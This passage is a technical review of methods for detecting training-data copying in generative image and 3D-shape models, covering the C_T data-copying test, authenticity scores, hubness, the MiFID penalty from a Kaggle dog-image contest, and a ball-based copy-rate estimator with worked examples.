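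Networks also differ in which parts of an image they respond to. Stein and colleagues mapped the regions that most affected the Fréchet distance with each network. In photographs of faces, these regions were typically outside the face for Inception. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, responded mainly to features such as eyes and lips, while DINOv2 responded to the structure of the whole image. Networks that learn by filling in masked parts of images responded to textures and shapes throughout. The maps don't measure copying, but they suggest that a check with Inception could miss a copied face against a new background.

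Copy-detection networks learn from pairs of images, each made up of an original and an edited version, such as a crop or a recoloured copy. Training moves the representations of the two images in a pair closer together and those of different images further apart, even if they show the same kind of object. This suits the task better than training a network to recognise objects. However, the network may miss a copy altered in a way that wasn't in its training, and a generator's alterations need not resemble ordinary photo editing.

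### Distances in many dimensions

Inception has 2,048 features and DINOv3 has 4,096, and in so many dimensions the distances between random images tend to be nearly equal. Suppose every image has 2,048 independent features, each a standard Gaussian number. The distance from a sample to a random training image is then about 64, with a standard deviation of only 0.9. Among 50,000 training images, the nearest is at a distance of about 60, and the second nearest is usually less than 1% farther away. A ratio of nearest to second-nearest distance below one third would almost never occur by chance, so a close copy stands out. But a nearest neighbour at 60 is barely more similar to the sample than a random image is. Real features are correlated and vary in fewer independent ways, so the effect is weaker for them.

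Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, study a related problem called hubness, in which some points (hubs) are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others and some (antihubs) are among the neighbours of none. Among 20,000 Gaussian points, they found far more hubs and antihubs in 32 dimensions than in 4. This happens because independent directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the squared distance between two points is roughly the sum of their squared distances from the centre. A point slightly nearer the centre is therefore nearer to almost every other point. The flat picture that was closer than a shifted original is an extreme case of this.

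Salvy and colleagues trace hubs to changes in density across the data, which is why collecting more data does not remove them. High dimension alone does not create hubs, since points spread evenly over a sphere have none. Salvy and colleagues also found hubs in the feature spaces that researchers use to evaluate generative models.

The same geometry can make ordinary samples look like copies, much as it brought blended images closer to held-out ones in the tests of FLD. Suppose the training images all lie at distance $b$ from the centre of the feature space, a generator's slightly blander images lie at distance $0.9b$, and all the images lie in unrelated directions. Generated images are then about 5% closer to training images than training images are to each other. In enough dimensions, nearly all of them would count as copies under the authenticity metric, although the generator has reproduced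 no training image.

Hubs can also push the authenticity score up. The nearest training example to a sample is often a hub, and a hub usually has another training example closer to it than the sample is, so the sample counts as authentic. This may be why 72% of real CIFAR-10 test images counted as authentic, compared with the 38% expected in a plane.

To reduce hubness, Salvy and colleagues start from a method that rescales distances. If $\mu_i$ is the average distance from point $i$ to its nearest neighbours, the method divides the distance between points $i$ and $j$ by $\sqrt{\mu_i\mu_j}$, then repeats the process until every point has the same average. It reduced hubness more than the alternatives for all 17 combinations of dataset and feature network they tried. They adapted it to generated samples to improve measures of realism and coverage. This kind of rescaling could make copies harder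 to detect, because a group of duplicates has a small $\mu$ and the correction would push a copy of them farther away.

### Which measures found real copies

Stein and colleagues searched for copies in the output of 41 generative models trained on four image datasets, with up to 100,000 images from each model. They used the calibrated distance on raw pixels, with $k=50$ for most datasets. For ImageNet they used $k=3$ and searched only within each class. On CIFAR-10, most of the 13 models produced exact copies, and the more capable models copied more than weaker ones such as NVAE, a VAE. They found no conclusive pixel-level copies on ImageNet, the FFHQ faces or a collection of bedroom photographs. They did find some looser matches with the same content but different pixels, including fewer than 0.5% of the images from one diffusion model for ImageNet.

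They then tested whether automatic scores could find the same problem. The scores included authenticity, the percentage of overfit Gaussians, and $C_T$, from Meehan and colleagues' data-copying test. $C_T$ compares generated and held-out points by their distance to the training set, and a strongly negative value indicates copying.

Authenticity and $C_T$ both detected copying in a controlled experiment. Stein and colleagues encoded training images with a VAE that had 62 layers of latent codes and was trained on 63,000 faces. They kept the codes from a varying number of the first layers and drew the rest at random. Keeping more layers gave closer reconstructions. Authenticity fell from nearly 100% with no layers kept to 20% with 41. $C_T$ was positive when few layers were kept and became increasingly negative beyond 15 layers.

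The scores did worse when something other than copying changed. The next experiment used several hypothetical models and 1,000 training points from five Gaussian clusters in a plane. It also included a modified $C_T$ that compares each generated point's distance to the training set with its distance to the held-out set.

| Generated points | Authentic | $C_T$ | Modified $C_T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| New draws from the true distribution | 41% | −0.2 | 0.1 |
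| Only the five cluster centres | 20% | −16.1 | −0.9 |
| Random training points | 0% | −25.3 | −16.7 |
| Clusters 1.5 times too wide | 47% | 7.2 | −0.6 |
| Clusters 4.5 times too wide | 77% | 18.4 | 1.4 |

A model that outputs only the cluster centres has lost nearly all variety but has copied nothing. $C_T$ still gives it a strongly negative score, wrongly indicating copying, because the centres lie where training points are dense. The modified version avoids this error because the centres are about as close to held-out points as to training points. Authenticity rises as the clusters get too wide, so a higher score can partly reflect unrealistic samples.

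The same confusion appears with trained models. Stein and colleagues sampled one ImageNet diffusion model, DiT-XL-2, at two settings of guidance, which pushes samples towards typical members of a class. Stronger guidance lowered authenticity from 85% to 61% and $C_T$ from 34 to −43, although the model's weights were the same. Guidance could have increased copying, but reduced variety within each class is a more likely explanation, because the modified $C_T$ fell only from −3.3 to −5.2.

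On CIFAR-10, $C_T$ was above 43 for all 13 models, which would normally mean no copying, even though most of them had produced exact copies. A score averaged over the whole output can easily miss a few copies. Stein and colleagues also recomputed authenticity and $C_T$ with test images in place of the training set. The results followed almost the same pattern, even though the models could not have memorized the test images, apart from a few that nearly duplicate training images. Both scores were therefore mostly measuring something other than memorization.

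The results also depended on the feature network. With Inception, models that copied more had lower authenticity and $C_T$ scores, as expected. With CLIP, authenticity showed no clear trend, but the modified $C_T$ tracked copying well. With DINOv2, only the modified $C_T$ correlated with copying in the expected direction, and only weakly.

Stein and colleagues recommend searching directly for copies with the calibrated distance, even though it takes a lot of work. They found no single setting of $k$ and the threshold that worked for every model and dataset, and they advise against using the share of copies to compare models. But their test of the automatic scores compares models this way, using that share as the reference. The share is based on pixel distances, so it probably misses shifted or recoloured copies, and a score could differ from it and still be right. The stronger evidence against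 authenticity and $C_T$ comes from the artificial clusters and the swapped test set, which do not depend on the pixel search.

### A competition that rewarded low FID

Copying is most likely to matter when someone gains from it. *On Training Sample Memorization* (Bai, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a Kaggle contest in generating dog pictures, where the top five teams won $2,000 each. Each team had 20,579 photographs of dogs for training, and 924 teams submitted more than 11,000 sets of generated pictures. Each submission could run for up to nine hours on one GPU, without internet access, to produce 10,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels.

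The organisers expected teams to copy the training images because copying gives a good FID. They therefore multiplied each FID by a penalty. Let $\bar d$ be the average distance from a generated image to its nearest training image, measured as one minus the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors. The memorization-informed FID, or MiFID, is

$$\mathrm{MiFID}=\begin{cases}\mathrm{FID}/(\bar d+\epsilon) & \text{if }\bar d<\tau,\\ \mathrm{FID} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

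where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Since lower scores are better, dividing by a small $\bar d$ is a heavy punishment. If $\tau$ were 0.2, an average distance of 0.19 would multiply the FID by about five, while 0.21 would bring no penalty.

The penalty also depends on an average, so occasional copying doesn't trigger it. Suppose new images have an average distance of 0.3 and copies have a distance of zero. With $\tau$ at 0.2, more than a third of the output would have to be copies before the penalty applied.

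Bai and colleagues checked the code of the 1,000 best submissions by hand and found several ways to cheat. Some teams cropped, blended or added noise to training photographs. Others trained a network to map each input in a list to a particular training image. Still others passed training images through an autoencoder, whose slight compression helped them avoid the penalty. A VAE could cheat in the same way if its decoder received the codes of training images instead of random ones.

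The most elaborate method was a "memorization GAN". Entrants first trained the discriminator only on real photographs, so that it learned to recognise the training images. Then they froze the discriminator and trained the generator to produce images that it accepted, with a separate input for each photograph. These GANs got some of the best FIDs in the contest, and the organisers eventually banned them after a long debate.

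MiFID made the review about five times faster but could not replace it, because some honest entries fell below the threshold and some cheats stayed above it. The public ranking used features from Inception. For the final ranking, the organisers chose NASNet, another image classifier, because it separated cheats from honest entries more cleanly. Memorization distances covered about twice as wide a range with NASNet. The organisers set the final threshold after submissions had closed, so it fitted this contest's entries and might not suit other models.

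Across about 500 honest submissions, Bai and colleagues found a correlation above 0.95 between FID and memorization distance, so models with better FIDs produced images closer to the training set. They call this unintentional memorization and consider it a serious problem, but their evidence doesn't establish that. A model that draws more realistic dogs should get closer to all photographs of dogs, including ones it never saw, and the memorization distance uses only the training set. They accept that some correlation is natural, but point out that it persists among the top 100 entries, where people can barely see a difference in quality. FID may still detect differences that people cannot see. Comparing distances to training photographs with distances to held-out ones would have separated the two explanations.

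### The size of the training set

More training data usually makes copying rarer. Feng and colleagues (2021) reported this for GANs in *When Do GANs Replicate?*, and Pham found the same for diffusion models on four image datasets. Diffusion models with more parameters kept copying up to larger training sets. Pham also measured how close each sample was to other generated samples. Near the training set size at which copying faded, the models repeatedly produced some images that were not in the training set. The birthday test could not distinguish these repeated images from copies.

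*Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) reports that samples were farther from the training data when the training set was smaller. The experiment used a combination of three generators and three discriminators, trained on data from three Gaussian clusters in 1,024 dimensions. The GANs also performed worse with smaller training sets, so their samples were probably farther from all real data. The greater distance need not conflict with a fall in the share of copies as the training set grows, because the average distance can rise when a model becomes less accurate.

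Stein and colleagues found exact copies only on CIFAR-10, although FFHQ is only slightly larger, with 70,000 images compared with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Dataset size therefore doesn't fully explain copying. CIFAR-10 contains many duplicates, and its images have 3,072 pixel values each, compared with 196,608 for the version of FFHQ in that study. Both differences probably make CIFAR-10 images easier to reproduce exactly.

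## Testing whether samples lie nearer the training set than new data do

The authenticity score uses the spacing between training images as the standard for whether a sample is too close to one of them. Meehan and colleagues instead use the distances from held-out images to the training set $T$, because these show how close images come to $T$ without copying.

### Ranking the distances

Let $r(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to its nearest training example, usually in a feature space. The test compares $m$ generated points with $n$ held-out points in four steps.

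1. Compute $r(x)$ for every point in $G$ and $H$.
2. Sort all $m+n$ distances together and rank them, starting from 1 for the smallest.
3. Add up the ranks of the generated points and subtract $m(m+1)/2$, the lowest total they could have. The result, $U$, is the number of pairs of one generated and one held-out point in which the generated point is farther from $T$.
4. Convert $U$ to a z-score:
$$Z_U=\frac{U-mn/2}{\sqrt{mn(m+n+1)/12}}.$$

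This is the Mann–Whitney test, a standard method from 1947. The null hypothesis is that the generated point is farther from the training set than the new data point exactly half the time. If so, $U$ averages $mn/2$, and with more than about 20 points in each set, $Z_U$ roughly follows a standard normal distribution. A strongly negative $Z_U$ suggests data-copying, while a strongly positive one suggests underfitting, here meaning that generated points lie farther from the training set than new data do.

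Suppose the held-out distances are 3, 5, 6 and 8, and the generated distances are 1, 2, 4 and 7. The generated points have ranks 1, 2, 4 and 7, which add up to 14, and subtracting 10 gives $U=4$. Counting pairs gives the same answer. The generated point is farther in 4 of the 16 pairs, since 4 exceeds one held-out distance and 7 exceeds three. Under the null hypothesis, $U$ has mean 8 and standard deviation 3.46, so $Z_U$ is about −1.15. This is weak evidence, because 12 of the 70 equally likely orderings of four generated and four held-out points give a $U$ of 4 or less, for a p-value of 0.17. With 100 points in each set and the same proportion of pairs, $Z_U$ would be about −6.1, which would almost never happen by chance.

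Comparing average distances would be simpler, but outliers and the choice of distance can make the averages erratic, according to UCSD ML's account of the test. Changing the held-out distance of 8 to 800 would raise the held-out average from 5.5 to 203.5 and leave $U$ at 4. Squaring all the distances would not change $U$ either. But $U$ does not measure how close the generated samples are to the training set. Shrinking the generated distances of 1 and 2 to 0.001 and 0.002 could turn loose resemblances into near-duplicates, and $U$ would still be 4.

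$Z_U$ also depends on both the strength of an effect and the amount of data. Suppose a share $c$ of the generated images are exact copies and the rest are equivalent to new draws from $P$. A copy is never farther from $T$ than a held-out image, and the other images are farther half the time, so the generated image is farther in $(1-c)/2$ of the pairs on average. The table shows the results for sets of equal size. The last column gives the share of copies at which the average $Z_U$ reaches −1.64, the usual one-sided cutoff for significance at the 0.05 level.

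| Points in each set | $Z_U$ with 1% copies | $Z_U$ with 10% copies | Copies needed for −1.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.1 | −1.2 | 13% |
| 1,000 | −0.4 | −3.9 | 4.2% |
| 10,000 | −1.2 | −12.2 | 1.3% |

Even with 10,000 points in each set, the test would usually miss a model that copies 1% of the time, though it is sensitive to tiny shifts that affect every image. At this sample size, a $Z_U$ of −2 means that the generated image is farther from the training set than the held-out image in 49.2% of pairs instead of 50%.

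### Cell by cell

A model can copy training images in one region and generate distorted images in another, and the two faults can cancel in $Z_U$. Suppose 50 of 100 generated images are copies from one region, and the other 50 are distorted images from a second region, farther from $T$ than any held-out image. The held-out set also has 100 images, split equally between the regions. If we pair every generated image with every held-out image, the generated image is farther from $T$ in exactly half of the pairs, so $Z_U$ is zero. Testing each region separately gives −8.6 for the region with copies and +8.6 for the region with distorted images.

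Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the space into cells by running k-means on the training set, and compute a separate score $Z_\pi$ in each cell $\pi$. To summarise them in one number, they take an average weighted by $h_\pi$, the share of held-out points in the cell:

$$C_T=\frac{\sum_\pi h_\pi Z_\pi}{\sum_\pi h_\pi}.$$

The sums leave out cells with too few generated points, so $C_T$ does not detect regions that the model has dropped. The bin-counting test checks for dropped regions.

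Comparing distances within cells also prevents over-representation of a region from being mistaken for copying. Suppose real data fall equally into a dense region and a sparse one, where every distance to the training set is much larger. A model draws perfectly within each region but puts 80% of its samples in the dense one. When each generated point is paired with each new real point, the generated point is farther from the training set in only 35% of pairs. With 100 points in each set, this gives a $Z_U$ of −3.7. Within each cell, the two sets of distances have the same distribution, so $C_T$ is about zero.

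But $C_T$ is still an average, and it is also zero in the example with copies and distorted images. According to UCSD ML's account, $C_T$ shows whether a model tends to copy in the regions where real data are most common, not whether it copies anywhere. Detecting copying in a single region requires looking at the individual cell scores, but a cell can score low by chance. If a model copies nothing and the test uses 20 cells, at least one cell will score below −1.64 about 64% of the time. Cells can also be too coarse to isolate copying, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues show with a counterexample on two half-moons.

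Meehan and colleagues suggest reading $C_T$ as a number of standard deviations, but its scale depends on the number of cells. Averaging $k$ independent scores of equal weight shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to $1/\sqrt{k}$. If the 100 generated and 100 held-out points that gave −6.1 fall evenly into four cells, with the same proportion in each, every cell's score is −3.0, and so is their average, $C_T$. The standard deviation has also halved, so the evidence is about as strong as before. $C_T$ values from studies with different sample sizes or numbers of cells are therefore not comparable.

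### What the theory guarantees

Let $\Delta$ be the true probability that a generated point is farther from $T$ than a new real one. Meehan and colleagues prove that $U/mn$ converges to $\Delta$ as the samples grow, and they bound the probability of an error of $t$ or more. Majhi and Bagchi note that the published bound omits a factor of 2. With it restored, the bound is

$$\Pr\left(\left|\frac{U}{mn}-\Delta\right|\ge t\right)\le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2t^2mn}{m+n}\right).$$

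With 1,000 points in each set, the probability of an error of 0.1 or more is below 1 in 10,000. With 2,000 generated points and 50 held-out ones, the bound on that probability is 0.75, and unlimited generated points would lower it only to 0.74, because $mn/(m+n)$ cannot exceed $n$, the number of held-out points. The bound is cautious, since the actual probability with 2,000 and 50 points is about 0.016 when $Q=P$. But the size of the held-out set still limits the test's precision, however many images the model produces.

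Meehan and colleagues also prove that if $Q=P$ and ties have probability zero, $U/mn$ has expected value one half and $Z_U$ has expected value zero. These expected values don't imply that $Q=P$, as the cancelling regions show. They prove no comparable result for $C_T$ and leave its guarantees to future work.

Their other result is the lemma that links distance to likelihood for the kernel density estimator. Let $w_t(x)$ be the probability, given a point $x$, that it came from the bump centred on training point $t$. Apart from a constant, the expected log-likelihood of new data in $d$ dimensions is

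$$-d\log\sigma+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\log\sum_{t\in T}e^{-\|x-t\|^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $\sigma$ to zero gives

$$d\sigma^2=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\sum_{t\in T}w_t(x)\,\|x-t\|^2.$$

The average squared distance between a sample from the model and its own centre is also $d\sigma^2$. Averaging over the possible centres with weights $w_t$ does not change this value. So at the best width, generated and new points have the same average weighted squared distance to the training set. Unless $\sigma$ is large, nearly all the weight is on the nearest training point, so the average of $r(x)^2$ is about the same for both.

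The lemma makes zero a reasonable target for the test. However, it equates average squared distances, while $Z_U$ depends on which point is more often farther away. These two conditions agree if the distance distributions have the same shape, but can otherwise disagree.

### Kernel estimators with a known best width

Meehan and colleagues first tried $C_T$ on the two-moons kernel estimators, where the Fréchet distance and precision and recall had not detected copying. $C_T$, averaged over ten generated sets at each width, was close to zero at the width with the highest held-out likelihood, sharply negative for narrower kernels and sharply positive for wider ones. The gap between training and held-out likelihood also revealed overfitting in the narrow kernels, but it shrank steadily as the kernels widened and did not reveal underfitting.

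For MNIST, they trained an autoencoder to compress each digit to 64 numbers, using a loss that rewarded perceptual similarity, then fitted the kernel estimators and ran the tests on these codes. They did not use the pixels directly because 784 dimensions are too many for a kernel estimator to fill in the space between images.

$C_T$ again moved from strongly negative to strongly positive as the kernel widened, but it was slightly negative at the width with the highest likelihood, wrongly indicating mild copying. Meehan and colleagues say it rose from about −13 to 13 over a fairly narrow range of widths that includes the best one. With 10,000 held-out and 10,000 generated digits, −13 is a small effect. If all the points were in a single cell, it would mean that the generated digit was farther from the training set than the held-out digit in about 45% of pairs, rather than 50%.

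The error may arise because the lemma concerns average squared distances, while $C_T$ compares ranks. In 64 dimensions, a kernel estimator's samples all lie at roughly the same distance from their centres, but real digits vary in their distance from the training set. Suppose a fifth of the held-out digits, such as plain 1s, have a squared distance of 1 and the rest have a squared distance of 4. The average is 3.4, so by the lemma the generated digits should also average 3.4 at the best width. Most generated digits are then nearer to the training set than the typical held-out digit is, and a generated digit is farther than a held-out one in only about a third of pairs. The real spread of distances must be less extreme, but any skew in this direction would make $C_T$ negative at the best width.

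### VAEs of different widths

The twenty MNIST VAEs of Meehan and colleagues each had an encoder with three hidden layers that roughly halved in width towards the latent code, such as 400, 200 and 100 units for a 50-dimensional code. Before computing distances, they passed both the real and the generated digits through the same autoencoder, which was separate from the VAE under test.

As the VAEs grew, $C_T$ fell from positive to negative, but over a much smaller range than for the kernel estimators, as expected for models that were not forced to copy. The one-nearest-neighbour test's accuracy was above 50% for every VAE, so it did not show where underfitting ended and copying began.

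Most of the VAEs had both negative-scoring and positive-scoring cells. In one model, one cell scored −8.54, and its samples looked like blurry replicas of their nearest training digits. Another cell scored +3.30, and its samples did not look much like any training digit. A single score for the whole model would have hidden this difference.

### BigGAN with 50 held-out images per class

Meehan and colleagues tested BigGAN, a pretrained GAN that generates images of a requested ImageNet class. They treated three classes, coffee, soap bubbles and schooners, as separate models. Each class had 1,300 training images, 2,000 generated images and only 50 held-out images. They measured distances between the images' Inception features, reduced to the 64 directions in which the training images varied most.

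They could not retrain BigGAN at different sizes, so they varied its truncation threshold. BigGAN redraws any random input that exceeds this threshold, so a low threshold keeps the latent codes near the centre and makes the images more typical and less varied. $C_T$ stayed well below zero for all three classes until the threshold was close to its maximum. UCSD ML's account suggests that truncation may increase copying from the training set, rather than trade variety for quality as BigGAN's creators describe.

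That conclusion is doubtful. Truncation changes which codes BigGAN uses but not what it has learned, and, as Majhi and Bagchi object, a model can get a negative score by concentrating its samples where real data are dense. The one-nearest-neighbour test, which this time could include every training image, also gives reason for caution, because its accuracy on those images stayed near 50% at every threshold. A generator that output 1,300 training images drawn at random would have lowered that accuracy to 37% or less. The result is evidence against wholesale copying, though it does not rule out a slight bias towards the training set.

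The 50 held-out images per class also limited the test to three cells, averaging about 17 held-out images each. At least one cell must have had fewer than 20, which is too few for the usual normal approximation. In a cell with 17 held-out and 667 generated images, $Z_U$ cannot go below about −7, even if every generated image is an exact copy of a training image.

Meehan and colleagues show a coffee cell with a score of −1.46 and a soap-bubble cell with a score of −1.00 as examples of copying at a threshold of 2, the highest they used. The coffee images mostly show a cup on a saucer, and the bubble images mostly show a single large bubble against a blurred background. But if BigGAN copied nothing, at least one of three cells would score −1.46 or lower about 20% of the time. The cells with positive scores, +1.40 and +0.71, are no more conclusive, although some of their images are visibly distorted.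 The schooner samples in the copied and underfit cells looked almost the same, and Meehan and colleagues suspect that a finer division is necessary. They say the test's main limitation is that it needs held-out data.

### Which images count as new

The test also depends on how the held-out images are chosen. *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (Bai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) applied $C_T$ to three GANs trained on CIFAR-10. In order of increasing complexity, they were SAGAN, BigGAN, and BigGAN with data augmentation, which alters the images during training to stop the discriminator from overfitting. The more complex GANs had better FIDs and more negative $C_T$ scores, so augmentation did not prevent the generator from moving closer to the training set.

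This is better evidence than the correlation between FID and memorization distance in the dog-picture contest. A model that improves without copying should get closer to the training images only until it is as close as new real images are. That point is a score of zero, and these GANs scored below it.

The value of $C_T$ depends on the reference images. The CIFAR-10 test set contains many near-duplicates of training images, which shortens held-out distances and raises $C_T$. Bai and colleagues therefore used CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection whose makers inspected the ten nearest neighbours of each image and removed near-duplicates. $C_T$ was highest with the original test set, lower with a partly cleaned version and lowest with CIFAR-10.1.

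Bai and colleagues regard CIFAR-10.1 as the stricter standard, but it may be too strict. If new draws from the original source would sometimes nearly duplicate a training image, removing such near-duplicates makes the held-out set farther from $T$ than $P$ is, so a perfect model would score below zero. With the original test set, however, a model can reproduce some training images and still be no closer to $T$ than the held-out images are. Comparing models on the same held-out set is therefore safer than relying on the sign of a single score.

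Bai and colleagues also reduced copying in a GAN. During each generator update, they discarded samples whose nearest training image was closer than a chosen threshold, so that training did not push those samples even closer. In BigGAN, raising the threshold to 0.13 (in cosine distance between Inception features) brought $C_T$ closer to zero with almost no effect on FID. At 0.16, image quality got worse and $C_T$ was still negative. $C_T$ changed most for the classes where it had been most negative, which tended to be manufactured objects such as cars and ships. The method directly prevents small distances in Inception's feature space, so $C_T$ was almost certain to improve there. But it also improved with other feature networks, which suggests that the generator had not just kept copying in ways that Inception's features miss.

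### Three-dimensional shapes

Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, applied the test to models, mostly diffusion models, that generate 3D objects such as chairs and lamps. They used only the global score, $Z_U$. To choose a distance, they checked by eye whether each of seven measures found nearly identical training shapes for 133 generated shapes. The most accurate was Light Field Distance, which compares two objects' silhouettes from ten viewpoints.

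They warn that a score at or above zero can mean either that a model generalizes or that its shapes are too poor to resemble anything in the training set. They therefore compare $Z_U$ only between models with similar Fréchet distances to test data. *Embedding Space Selection for Detecting Memorization and Fingerprinting in Generative Models* (2024), by contrast, treats a higher $C_T$ simply as a sign of less copying.

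Pu and colleagues first scored existing generators, using 100 generated and 100 held-out shapes for each. A dash marks a combination they did not report separately. Wavelet Generation and the unconditional LAS-Diffusion were trained only on chairs.

| Generator | $Z_U$, chairs | $Z_U$, whole training set |
|---|---|---|
| LAS-Diffusion, unconditional | −7.02 | – |
| LAS-Diffusion, by class | −4.93 | 0.46 |
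| Wavelet Generation | −1.35 | – |
| 3DShape2VecSet | 4.56 | 1.07 |
| Michelangelo | 9.25 | −0.33 |
| Trellis, small | – | −0.67 |
| Trellis, large | – | −1.57 |
| Trellis, extra-large | – | −2.19 |

A global score can hide copying within one class. The class-conditional LAS-Diffusion model scores 0.46 across all five classes it trained on, which gives no sign of copying, but its chairs alone score −4.93.

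Michelangelo's score of 9.25 for chairs means that when one of its chairs is paired with a held-out chair, the generated chair is farther from the training set 88% of the time. Pu and colleagues describe the generated chairs as clearly novel, but a model that matched the real distribution would score about zero. They assumed that the existing generators made good shapes and did not measure quality in this comparison, so their warning applies here. All the generated chairs came from the same general prompt, while the score of −0.33 came from varied training prompts.

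Wavelet Generation's score of −1.35 is within the range of chance, yet many of its chairs closely match training chairs, even among those ranked in the 60th to 80th percentiles by distance. Perhaps many held-out chairs also have near-duplicates in the training set, and the generated ones are not unusually close. The test would then be correct by its own definition, but someone looking for reproduced designs would still want to know about the close matches.

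In controlled experiments, Pu and colleagues compared 2,500 generated shapes with 2,500 held-out ones and measured quality by the Fréchet distance to test data. As their main model trained, $Z_U$ and the Fréchet distance both fell at first. After about 200,000 steps, the Fréchet distance levelled off while $Z_U$ kept falling, so further training brought the shapes closer to the training set without improving their quality. Training on randomly rotated shapes took longer to reach similar quality, but $Z_U$ was then −1.66 instead of −3.12. With samples this large, both values are small effects. They mean that the generated shape was farther from the training set than the held-out shape in 48.6% and 47.5% of pairs, respectively.

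Changing the distance measure could reverse the result. One shape generator scored −5.60 with Light Field Distance, +2.49 with the copy-detection network SSCD and +15.70 with DINOv2. An image generator trained on pictures of the same objects scored −8.71 with SSCD and +8.58 with DINOv2. Pu and colleagues have a reason to prefer Light Field Distance for shapes, because it found lookalikes best, but the 133 shapes in that comparison came from models they had already judged to generalize poorly. Light Field Distance may be less reliable for models that copy less obviously.

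Prompts can also bias the score. Pu and colleagues generated shapes from training captions, and they acknowledge that this may lower $Z_U$ even for a model that generalizes. A shape generated from a detailed caption is meant to resemble the training shape that the caption describes, whereas held-out shapes are not made to match any training shape. They suggest that captions from the test set could give a more accurate score.

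## Detecting copies of individual training points

Dividing the data space into cells stops copying in one region from cancelling distortion in another, but the two can still cancel inside a single cell. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a generator that does this on the half-moons, the interlocking crescents used in earlier experiments. They drew 2,000 training points and picked 20 of them at random. With a chosen probability, the generator outputs one of those 20 points, shifted at random by at most 0.02. Otherwise it outputs a new point from $P$, shifted by up to 0.25, which blurs the crescents badly.

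When the copying probability is 40%, two in five samples are near-duplicates of just 20 training points. But the blurred samples tend to lie farther from the training set than held-out points do, so they offset the copies when Meehan and colleagues' test ranks all the distances together. Even with 20 cells, an average cell contains only one of the copied training points, along with a twentieth of the blurred samples.

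The copies are not especially close to the training set either. By a rough calculation for crescents of the usual size (radius 1), a held-out point is about 0.02 from its nearest training point on average, and a copy is about 0.013 from its original, so a distance threshold for single samples could not separate them. The copies stand out only because they repeat, with about 20 copies of each of the 20 points in a batch of 1,000 samples.

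### Balls that hold too many samples

Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore define copying by how much of the model's output falls near each training point. A generated sample is a copy of the training point $x$ if some ball $B$ centred on $x$ contains the sample and satisfies

$$Q(B)\ge\lambda P(B)\quad\text{and}\quad P(B)\le\gamma.$$

The user chooses $\lambda$ and $\gamma$. The constant $\lambda$, which must be greater than 1, sets how much the model must over-represent the ball to count as copying. The constant $\gamma$ keeps the ball small. Without it, a model that over-produced one broad kind of image would count as copying every training example of that kind. The copy rate is the share of the model's output that copies at least one training point.

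In the half-moons experiment, $\lambda$ was 20 and $\gamma$ was 0.00025, or 0.025%. At a copying probability of 40%, copies of each of the 20 points make up 2% of the model's output. Suppose a ball around one of these points contains all of its copies and 0.01% of the real distribution. The ball is small enough to qualify because 0.01% is below $\gamma$, and its share of the model's output is 200 times its share of the real distribution, which is ten times the threshold $\lambda$.

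A copycat has a copy rate of 100% if $P$ has a finite density, because $P$ assigns almost no probability to a tiny ball around a training point. A perfect model has a copy rate of zero, because $Q(B) = P(B)$ for every ball $B$. Blurred samples elsewhere can't offset an excess of samples in one ball. The copy rate is also easier to interpret than $C_T$, whose size depends on how many points and cells the tester used.

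However, the definition doesn't require the training point to have caused the excess, so, like the 2020 definition, it can flag a collapsed generator that outputs a single, typical invented face. With $n$ training images, a ball centered on the training image nearest to the invented face, and just large enough to reach that face, holds about $1/n$ of the real distribution on average. For 50,000 training images that is 0.002%, well below a $\gamma$ of 0.025%, so the generator would probably have a copy rate of 100% even though it copied nothing. Choosing a $\gamma$ far below $1/n$ makes this mistake unlikely.

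### Estimating the copy rate

The algorithm uses the training set and as many generated samples as it needs, but no held-out set. It estimates $Q(B)$ by counting the generated samples that fall in $B$. It can't estimate $P(B)$ by counting training points, because in a training set of 2,000, a ball that holds 0.025% of the real distribution contains on average only half a training point besides its centre.

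It therefore extrapolates from larger balls. If the data vary in $k$ independent directions around a point, halving the radius of a small ball divides its probability by about $2^k$. This $k$ is the intrinsic dimension. Let $N(x,r)$ be the number of training points within $r$ of $x$, and let $r_b$ be the radius at which that number reaches a chosen minimum $b$. The estimate is

$$\hat P(x,r)=\begin{cases}N(x,r)/n & \text{if } N(x,r)\ge b,\\[4pt] \dfrac{b}{n}\left(\dfrac{r}{r_b}\right)^{k} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

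For example, suppose $k=2$ and 400 of 2,000 training points lie within 0.5 of $x$. A ball of radius 0.01 around $x$ is 50 times narrower, so its estimated probability is $0.2/50^2$, or 0.008%. If $k$ is unknown, the algorithm can estimate it by comparing the radii of balls that hold $b$ and $2b$ training points.

1. Draw a large batch of generated samples.
2. Around each training point, consider every radius at which the ball takes in another generated sample. The ratio of generated to real probability peaks at these radii, so there is no need to check any others.
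3. Keep the largest radius at which the share of generated samples in the ball is at least $\lambda\hat P$ and $\hat P$ is at most $\gamma$.
4. Draw a fresh batch of generated samples and report the share that falls inside any of the chosen balls.

The fresh batch matters because a ball can qualify by chance. Even for a perfect model, about one in $\lambda$ training points has generated samples close enough to make a ball around it look overfull. With $\lambda=20$ and 2,000 training points, about 100 balls qualify this way. Nearly all are so small that fresh samples almost never land in them, so they add almost nothing to the reported rate.

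The first batch has to be large when a model copies many training images but each one only rarely. If a model outputs only copies of its 50,000 training images, all equally often, each image makes up 0.002% of its output, so a million samples contain about 20 copies of each.

### The half-moons results

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared their algorithm with the cell-based test, for which they took the lowest score in any cell. The table gives the median p-value over ten runs. The first column of results is for a perfect generator, with $Q=P$.

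| Test | Perfect | 10% copies | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-rate algorithm | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 cell | 0.541 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.858 | 0.026 |
| 5 cells | 0.113 | 0.976 | 0.780 | 0.081 | 0.007 |
| 10 cells | 0.090 | 0.814 | 0.294 | 0.013 | 0.000 |
| 20 cells | 0.035 | 0.279 | 0.093 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

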